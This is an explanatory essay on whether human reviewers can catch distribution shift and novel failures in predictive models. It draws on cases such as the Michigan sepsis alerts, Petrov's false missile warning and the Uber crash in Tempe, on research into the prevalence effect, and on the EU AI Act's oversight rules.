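# Whether human review protects against distribution shift and novel algorithmic failures

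## Distribution shift, novel failures and what a reviewer can do about them

In human review, a person sees a model's output before or soon after it takes effect and can change or stop it. The reviewer may be a nurse who receives an alert, a call worker who reads a risk score or a purchasing manager who approves an order. In early 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital was using a model from the software company Epic Systems that alerts staff when a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, passes a threshold. Within about four weeks of the arrival of patients with COVID-19, nurses were reporting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). Defenders of human review value it for events like this one. Sceptics doubt that reviewers usually notice when a model has stopped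 working, and some would rather rely on statistical monitoring. The dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary, because "the model failed" and "the human caught it" can each mean several things.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A predictive model learns from examples. Each example pairs an input x (a patient's age, temperature and blood results) with an outcome y (sepsis or no sepsis). The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the joint distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

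P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome given an input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given an outcome. One common scheme, set out in a table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), names each kind of shift after the factor that changes.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, which look different but still show cats and dogs. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives a commercial example in which customers buy different things as the seasons change, while fraudsters keep using the same methods.

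In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, influenza produces much the same symptoms in July as in January, but far more people have it in January. Suppose that 80% of people with influenza have a fever and 10% of people without it do. In a month when 2% of a clinic's patients have influenza, the chance that a feverish patient has it is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. When 20% of patients have influenza, the chance is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. A model fitted to the summer's patients will therefore understate the risk in winter. P(y | x) also changes, but only because the disease became more common.

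*Concept drift*, also called concept shift, is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now goes with a different outcome. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of American names for soft drinks, which vary by region, and diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise. In the extreme case, every answer to a yes-or-no question reverses, and a model that was always right becomes always wrong even though the inputs look the same.

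A shift is not always harmful. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, point out that developers often build models to stay accurate under certain changes, such as a change in an object's position in a picture. They also distinguish a shift, which is a property of a whole stream of data, such as a ward full of unusual patients, from an *out-of-distribution case*, which is a single input that would have been very improbable under the training distribution, such as one unusual patient. They argue that a monitor can identify only covariate shift when nobody yet knows the correct outcomes, because concept drift shows only in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

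Real shifts usually combine more than one kind of change. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, trained a model on emergency attendances in Southampton, England, to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and tested it on attendances before and during the first months of COVID-19. The probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one fell from 0.856 to 0.826. They found it hard to tell whether more patients now belonged to groups that the model had always handled poorly or whether the relation between symptoms and admission had changed. The same uncertainty applies to the Michigan alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the pandemic altered the relation between fever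 and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that cancelled operations had left the hospital with sicker patients, which could raise the share of patients with alerts without making the model less accurate.

### Data faults, adversarial inputs and novel failures

A *data fault* is an error in the way information reaches the model. The supplement to the letter by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly deteriorated when the data-management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. It also cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time of a change in diagnosis codes, in which one diagnostic category in six abruptly rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%. A lasting data fault, unlike a single mistyped number, is a shift in the strict sense,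 because it changes the distribution of the recorded values the model works on, even if the patients have not changed.

An *adversarial input* is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists manipulated road signs among the hazards for self-driving cars. One altered sign is an out-of-distribution case, but it barely changes the overall distribution. If attackers send altered inputs steadily, they change the input distribution, P(x), and so cause a distribution shift as well.

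A *novel failure* is any kind of error that neither the developers nor earlier tests had anticipated, so the term depends on what people expected rather than on whether the data shifted. Every hospital expects the shift that winter influenza brings, so an error it causes is hardly novel. A model can also have an unsuspected flaw while the data stay the same. The same supplement describes a model that detected hip fractures from X-ray images alone and depended heavily on which scanner had produced the image. Its performance dropped when researchers compared images that matched on scanner and similar details. The flaw was there from the start, but a hospital that bought a new scanner might have been the first to find it. Some failures are both novel and out-of-distribution. EDPS gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against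 a bright sky, a combination that was scarce in the training data.

### Correcting a case, recognising a fault, stopping a system

A reviewer faced with any of these problems might correct the one output in front of them (*case-level correction*), recognise that the model as a whole no longer works as it did (*system-level detection*), or get the model stopped or repaired. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift over many patients and retraining the model. One person can do both jobs, and a radiologist who cannot repair the model can still warn somebody who can.

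European law also lists these abilities separately. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the 27 July 2026 version on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A separate point covers their ability to disregard or reverse an output, and another covers their ability to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

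Stopping a failing model takes the authority to switch it off as well as the insight to notice the problem. At Michigan, nurses raised the concern and a governance committee switched the model off. EDPS describes a weaker arrangement at Ofqual, the exams regulator. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

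### Sensitivity and false alarm rate

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer has to distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Performance is described by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

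| | Output wrong | Output right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Reviewer accepts | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity is 60 / 100, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 90 / 900, or 10%. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call the reviewer's acceptance of the 40 wrong outputs overtrust and the overriding of the 90 right ones undertrust. This reviewer does better than chance. But if the outputs are yes-or-no answers, every override reverses the answer, so the reviewer corrects 60 errors and introduces 90, and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. When right outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, even a modest false alarm rate can introduce more errors than the reviewer corrects.

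The same two measures apply to an alert model, but they count patients instead of outputs. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. Its sensitivity fell by about 9 percentage points and its false alarm rate rose by about 8. In a group of 100 later patients, 11 with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance.

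Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is a less reliable guide to a model's performance when the outcome becomes more common. In Southampton, the model's average precision rose during the pandemic because more of the people who came in needed admission, even though the model got worse at ranking patients. When Duckworth and colleagues held sensitivity at 75%, the worse ranking resulted in more false alarms.

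### Why good corrections can leave a fault undetected

A reviewer needs to know something about a case to correct it, but must compare many cases with past ones to detect a faulty system. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a glitch had fed some wrong inputs, often zeros, into a risk model. Call workers followed the score less often when it was wrong than when it was right. They could compare it with the caller's account and the family's records, and depart from it without knowing why it was wrong. The glitch was discovered only some time after the county had begun using the tool.

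Even a reviewer who recognises every error may not be able to tell that a model has broken, because working models make errors too. Suppose such a reviewer checks 20 outputs a day from a model that is normally wrong 10% of the time, and a fault doubles the error rate to 20%. The reviewer can expect two errors on a normal day and four on a bad one. If they report a problem whenever they find four or more errors in a day, they will do so on 59% of bad days and 13% of normal ones. These figures are again a sensitivity and a false alarm rate, but for days instead of single outputs. Keeping a running tally improves both considerably. Over a five-day week of 100 outputs, a threshold of 15 errors catches 92% of bad weeks and gives a false alarm in 7% of normal ones. If the 100 outputs are split among five people who don't share their counts, nobody has the weekly total. The calculation assumes that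 errors occur independently and that the reviewer knows the normal error rate, both of which favour the reviewer.

Correcting a model's errors can hide the fault that causes them. If reviewers fix most of the bad outputs without reporting them, the final decisions look normal, and anyone who monitors only those decisions has no reason to inspect the model.

Reviewers can also notice a problem without being able to correct it. The Michigan nurses could notice a flood of alerts without deciding which of them were false, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. A shift that makes an alert model miss patients is harder to notice, because the model produces no alert for those patients and a reviewer who sees only the alerts has nothing to review. De-Arteaga and colleagues call it an omission error when a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

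### Average accuracy, and the cases that test data leave out

Most experiments on human review have measured case-level performance on ordinary data, and their average result is discouraging. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54; where people were stronger, it did better than both, by 0.46. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. The combination did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results included the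 AI working alone. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), participants who could adjust recommended predictions of students' mathematics scores made them less accurate.

These averages don't measure how well review works under distribution shift. A shift can turn the stronger partner into the weaker one, and then the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues report for strong models may no longer apply. The experiments seldom create that situation. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, then test the model with and without human help. Both sets follow the same distribution by design, which Liu and colleagues call a best-case scenario for AI. Unusual cases are only as common in the test set as they were in the original data, and a disease or software fault that arose after the data were collected cannot appear at all, however large the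 random sample.

Liu and colleagues instead chose test cases that differed from the training data. For example, one can train a model to predict reoffending using data on older defendants, then test it on younger ones. This design lets researchers study shifted cases in the laboratory, but it still measures only whether a participant agrees with a right or wrong prediction about one defendant at a time.

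## The case that human review earns its cost in rare failures

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should obviously ignore the formula. Meehl generally favoured formulas, so the example was a concession to defenders of clinical judgment. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he explained that such a formula would have no term for broken legs because the sociologist he imagined had fitted and checked it on 750 cases, none of which involved one.

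If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg on a given evening, a sample of 750 people has a 47% chance of containing none, and one or two cases would be too few to estimate the effect on cinema attendance. A larger sample would include enough broken legs, but other events, such as burst pipes and sudden bereavements, would still be too rare to learn from. A human observer doesn't need past cases, because anyone who knows what a broken leg is can work out that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

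### Why a weaker forecaster might still help

The general argument for review assumes that people have information the model lacks. A nurse can see the patient, and a purchasing manager may have heard that a supplier is about to close. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants could change the advice of a central planning system. The merchants' changes lowered profit overall but raised it for products in their growth stage, which had little sales history. Removing the merchants' power to make changes because of the overall result would have lost the gain on these newer products.

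Defenders also hold that people understand causes. A model fitted to past cases relies on associations, such as the one between fever and bacterial sepsis, which can stop holding when circumstances change. A doctor who knows why bacterial infections cause fever can foresee, before the hospital has recorded any outcomes, that a new virus will cause it too and so make fever a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis.

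The remaining premise is that people and models make different errors. Suppose a model gets 10 cases in 1,000 badly wrong, and a reviewer with separate information misses 30% of these. Only three serious errors get through. But a reviewer who relies on the same corrupted record as the model may miss nearly all ten. The benefit of review therefore depends on how often the reviewer fails on the cases the model got wrong, which can be quite different from their overall failure rate.

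Defenders of human review can therefore accept the experiments in which people made a strong model's decisions worse on average. They see somewhat worse decisions in ordinary cases as the trade-off for protection against rare failures. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often reviewers depart from the model when nothing unusual has happened, and sceptics reply that people far too often think they have found a case that justifies overriding it.

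### Resilience among the roles of a human in the loop

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish nine roles a human may play in an automated system. In a corrective role, the person improves the system's outputs, for example by fixing an error or allowing for an unusual situation. In a resilience role, the person takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions. Other roles serve the people affected by a decision, as when a human gives reasons for it, protects their dignity or bears responsibility for the outcome. The person may also slow the process down, link the system to its users, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or stand in as a sign that somebody is paying attention.

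Meehl's observer has a corrective role, because the formula still works for everyone whose legs are intact. In the resilience role, a reviewer steps in when the system itself has failed, which may not happen for years. Experiments on ordinary cases therefore measure only the corrective role. Similarly, nobody would judge the value of having a pilot by how much the pilot improves on the autopilot during a calm cruise.

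Crootof and her co-authors want policymakers to regulate the whole system, including the human's part in it, rather than just add a person. They criticise what they call the MABA-MABA approach ("men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers list the strengths of each and assume that a combination will have both. A combined system can have faults of its own, such as a handover that leaves the person too little time to understand the situation. Someone who has to take over in an emergency needs practice, information and time, and an employer might see no reason to provide these to a person whose job is to approve routine outputs.

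### When a human limit improves an algorithm

Chen and colleagues give part of the argument a mathematical form. In their model, an algorithm recommends a number, such as a price, and a manager sets a cap on it from experience. Their example is a petrol station where the algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon. A station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager allows no more than $5.00. If x_a is the algorithm's number and x_h is the cap, the final decision is the smaller of the two:

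x̂ = min(x_a, x_h)

Let l(x) be the loss from choosing x, which is lowest at the best decision x* and never falls as x moves away from it in either direction. The cap changes the result only when it is below the algorithm's number, so its average benefit is

E[(l(x_a) − l(x_h)) · 1(x_h ≤ x_a)]

where E stands for an average and the last factor is 1 when the cap takes effect and 0 otherwise. A cap that is never below x* can only help, but a very high one seldom takes effect. A cap below x* sometimes replaces a good decision with a worse one. Since the manager doesn't know x*, the cap might do either.

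Chen and colleagues' first result is that a fixed cap set by a human usually ends up adding nothing when an algorithm keeps improving with more data. They prove that a cap set independently of the data is sure to help if, when it is too low, its mean squared error is at most half the algorithm's. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging past observations with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 observations, its mean squared error is 10²/100, or 1, so to meet this condition a cap that is too low must typically be within about 0.7 of the right answer. With 10,000 observations, it must be within about 0.07, but a manager's rule of thumb doesn't become ten times more precise as the data accumulate.

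The result changes when more data cannot remove the algorithm's error. This happens when the algorithm has no data on a competitor's prices, and a manager adds that information by matching a cheaper station. It also happens when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that its mathematical form does not match reality. In the paper's illustration, sales fall exponentially as the price rises, but the algorithm fits a straight line. Without fitting a model, the manager notes which trial price earned the most and keeps the algorithm's price between the trial prices just below and just above it.

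With a unit cost of 1 and trial prices from 1 to 10, the straight line leads the algorithm to a price of about 5. The best price is 4, but the manager's limits of 4 and 6 allow 5, so they change nothing. The limits matter once the trials cover a wider range and the line fits worse. With the same demand curve, eleven evenly spaced trial prices from 1 to 30 and no random noise, the algorithm chooses a price of 11.6. The manager's upper limit of 6.8 raises profit from 2.2 to 6.0, out of a possible 7.9.

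Contaminated data have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of past records overstate the outcome by 50 units. The algorithm's predictions will then be about 5 units too high, however many records there are. If the true values never exceed 100, a cap of 100 removes the excess from the highest predictions. Chen and colleagues show that the cap can be below the highest true value by as much as the average contamination, here 5 units, without making any prediction worse. The cap can therefore be less accurate when contamination is larger. They prove a related result for upper and lower limits when the new input is corrupted, which is closer to the wrong inputs in Allegheny County.

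The cap appeals to defenders of human review because the manager need not know what went wrong. It works whether a faulty sensor or a clerk's typing error produced the excess, so it offers some protection against a novel failure. But the manager could set the cap in advance and let software apply it, so that no person would have to review each output. The theorems support the use of human knowledge more directly than they support human review. They also leave out statistical methods for finding outliers, on the ground that these usually need some information about the contamination. And a cap corrects individual outputs without revealing that the algorithm is faulty.

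### Petrov and the false missile warning

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is probably the most famous case of a person recognising that a system has failed. On the night of 26 September, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that received early-warning satellite data. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. US-Soviet relations were unusually tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and he reported the warnings as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered them.

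Petrov could draw on information and reasoning that the satellite system did not use. He expected a surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He told the *Washington Post* in 1999 that people don't start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. His case fits all three of the defenders' premises, because he had extra information, understood why an attacker would launch many missiles at once, and did not depend on the sensor that had failed. He also judged that the system itself was malfunctioning, rather than just rejecting one output.

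The case proves that a person can catch such a failure under severe pressure, but it is very little evidence of how often people would. A reviewer who caught only one such failure in twenty could still succeed on a single trial, so one success rules out very few possible catch rates. The case is also subject to selection, because Petrov became famous for being right. An officer with the same doubts might have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles, and Petrov himself later described his odds as about even. No one can be sure that he prevented a war, because other officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to act on the warning.

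Petrov's success still deserves some weight. Nobody can run a hundred trials of a nuclear false alarm, so evidence about very rare failures will always include single cases. This case is stronger because his reasons are on record and would have been good ones even if he had turned out to be wrong. They also suggest that similar successes are more likely where the reviewer has independent evidence and a clear idea of what a real event would look like.

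### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act follows the same reasoning. Human oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is thus a safeguard against problems that testing and design have missed, including the anomalies and unexpected performance that the article mentions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

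Article 14 also addresses the sceptics' main worry, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. The text published by the European Commission requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this bias, "as appropriate and proportionate". It sets no minimum share of failures that an overseer must catch. A provider could perhaps comply with a well-designed screen and a good manual, even if the overseers missed most failures.

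Other articles of the Act supplement human review with duties that do not depend on one person's alertness. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Some of these data may come from deployers, so a provider could add up errors from many hospitals or offices, even when no single reviewer had seen enough of them to suspect a fault.

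As of December 2026, however, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

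Article 72 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It has had little practical effect so far because the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must monitor their systems against. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Many older systems will remain outside these rules even after the new dates. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will generally cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A distribution shift does not change a model's design, so an older model in a private company could become much less accurate without ever coming under Article 14.

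## The case that reviewers miss rare failures

To stop a rare failure, a reviewer must be paying attention when it happens, know enough to judge the case without the model, be willing to say that a usually reliable system is wrong, and act in time. A reviewer with an 80% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones, stops only 41% of failures. Sceptics argue that the real chances are often lower, and that they fall further as failures become rarer. Much of their evidence comes from control rooms, test cars and baggage searches, so it is weaker for reviewers whose work is less like the work in those settings.

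### Loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people left to take over an automated industrial plant in abnormal conditions lose the skills they need to do so. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator may overcorrect, making the plant's output swing above and below its target, and then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet an emergency demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse once the first people to monitor automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were replaced by operators who had never learned how.

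The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the intuition for what a draft has left out. The argument assumes that the reviewer no longer does the work unaided. That is true of someone whose whole job is to approve a system's outputs, but a nurse who receives sepsis alerts still examines patients on every shift.

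Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

Attention is a separate problem. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but then somebody must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

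She argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough, checking it is "an impossible task" for the operator, who has no better standard to check it against. Her argument holds only if the person and the computer work from the same information, and Petrov and the satellite system did not.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency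 braking to avoid possible radar interference. It had also designed its own software not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The operator had a clear view of the road and full authority to brake, and her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, so the event the software failed to handle was ordinary for a human driver.

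The NTSB regarded the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It concluded from laboratory and accident research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Defenders of human review can reasonably blame Uber's management, and the NTSB did count poor oversight of operators among the contributing causes. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely watched video from the operator-facing cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member and installed a system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

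Like Petrov's success, the crash is a single case that became known because of its outcome, so nobody can estimate a failure rate from it. It is still good evidence that training, a direct view of the scene and the authority to act are not enough when the reviewer has stopped looking.

### Why people miss rare targets

A reviewer who must approve every output cannot look away for as long as the driver of an automated car, but may still overlook one bad output among hundreds of good ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the *prevalence effect*.

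*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were much more reluctant to answer "present" (a shift of 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

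In a simple model, each display gives the searcher an impression of how target-like it is. The impression averages 0 without a target and 3 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A searcher who answers "present" whenever the impression exceeds 1.5 misses 7% of targets and gives false alarms on 7% of displays without one. Raising the threshold to 2.5 increases misses to 31% and cuts false alarms to 0.6%. If 1% of displays contain a target, the stricter searcher makes about 9 errors per 1,000 displays instead of 67. A searcher who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss more of the targets when they are rare, unless they have a reason to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm.

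Expertise offers little protection. Caruso and colleagues, whose analysis included radiologists and airport security officers, found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The effect may also be more severe at the frequencies that matter for rare failures. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

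Giving reviewers time to look may help more. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people search pictures of everyday objects for tools. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. As the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%, misses rose from 10% to 31% without the key and from 4% to 10% with it. The second increase was not statistically significant. Participants had often noticed the tool just after answering "absent". They took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and may not make such hasty errors.

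The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and only 20 rare targets per person, and later work is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The review of these attempts reports that only one helped. After bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people found more of the rare ones but also raised more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, which a chance to correct hasty answers might not fix.

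A novel failure should be harder for reviewers to find than these targets were for the searchers, who knew what to look for. But a distribution shift can make errors common, and the prevalence effect should then weaken if the reviewer realises this. The effect is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that people will catch isolated failures, or the first errors after a shift, than to doubt that they will ever notice a lasting shift.

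### Judging a model without outcomes

A reviewer usually can't tell that errors have become common until they learn how cases turned out. The *label delay* is the time between a prediction and the moment its correctness can be known. If the delay is 90 working days and a reviewer checks 20 outputs a day, they will check 1,800 outputs after a shift begins before learning how the first of them turned out. Some outcomes are never known, as when a bank refuses a loan and can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

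Until then, the reviewer can only compare the model's answers with their own. Suppose both give yes-or-no answers, the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26% of cases, and the model will be right in about two-thirds of those. If a fault doubles the model's error rate to 20%, disagreements rise only to 32%. Even with the model working normally, roughly one in ten batches of 100 cases would have at least 32 disagreements by chance. A reviewer who is partly swayed by the model's answers will see an even smaller rise.

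Prompt feedback on outcomes does not fully solve the problem, however. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in experiments that gave searchers feedback after every trial on whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which may make people even less inclined to report anything. Sceptics therefore cannot simply add the harm from missing feedback to the full prevalence effect measured in laboratories. A reviewer who gets no feedback may be less biased towards approval, but also less able to learn that the model has changed.

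Reviewers don't always use the evidence they have, even though they often have more than the algorithm's output and some outcomes arrive quickly. A nurse, for example, can see a patient deteriorate within hours. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) is the researchers' own account of a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. With the most misleading predictions, participants were 96% to 120% worse at separating emergencies from other cases than they were without AI, although they handled the same cases easily when unaided. Experienced staff at a bedside might resist bad advice better, since most participants were students and none could examine the patient.

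### Too many broken legs

Meehl returned to his broken-leg example in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. They still allowed that exception, but argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many others, and so overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones. In one study they cited, by Leli and Filskov, a formula for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction correctly identified 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians identified 58% on their own and 75% when they also saw the formula's result, so they would have done better by following it every time.

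Suppose that 1,000 cases include five true exceptions, and such a formula gets all five wrong. A clinician spots four of them but also mistakenly sees an exception in 2% of the other cases, or about 20. If the formula is right on 83% of those 20, reversing its answers introduces about 17 errors and corrects three by luck. The clinician therefore corrects seven errors and introduces about 17, despite catching most of the true exceptions.

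This result treats every error as equally serious. It also depends on the formula's accuracy, which a shift may reduce, and on how freely people override the formula. A clinician's hunch that a patient is unusual is not a plain fact like a broken leg, and its effect on the outcome is less obvious than a broken leg's effect on a trip to the cinema. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode more sparingly, though nobody had yet studied this adequately. Call workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones, which suggests that people can sometimes choose their exceptions well.

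Sceptics thus accuse reviewers both of trusting a model too much and of overriding it too often. Both can be true, because someone who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones will make both mistakes. This makes the problem harder to fix, since urging reviewers to be more suspicious may help them catch a rare failure but make their ordinary decisions worse, and urging them to override the model less often may have the opposite effect.

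### Oversight as permission to use a faulty system

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that ineffective review can do damage. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents, and concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably perform the tasks these policies give them. Yet the policies allow governments to use controversial systems as long as a person has the final say. This requirement reassures the public without fixing the system, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

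One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. These safeguards work only if judges can tell how much weight a flawed score deserves. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits his point about blame, though it involved a company rather than a government. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

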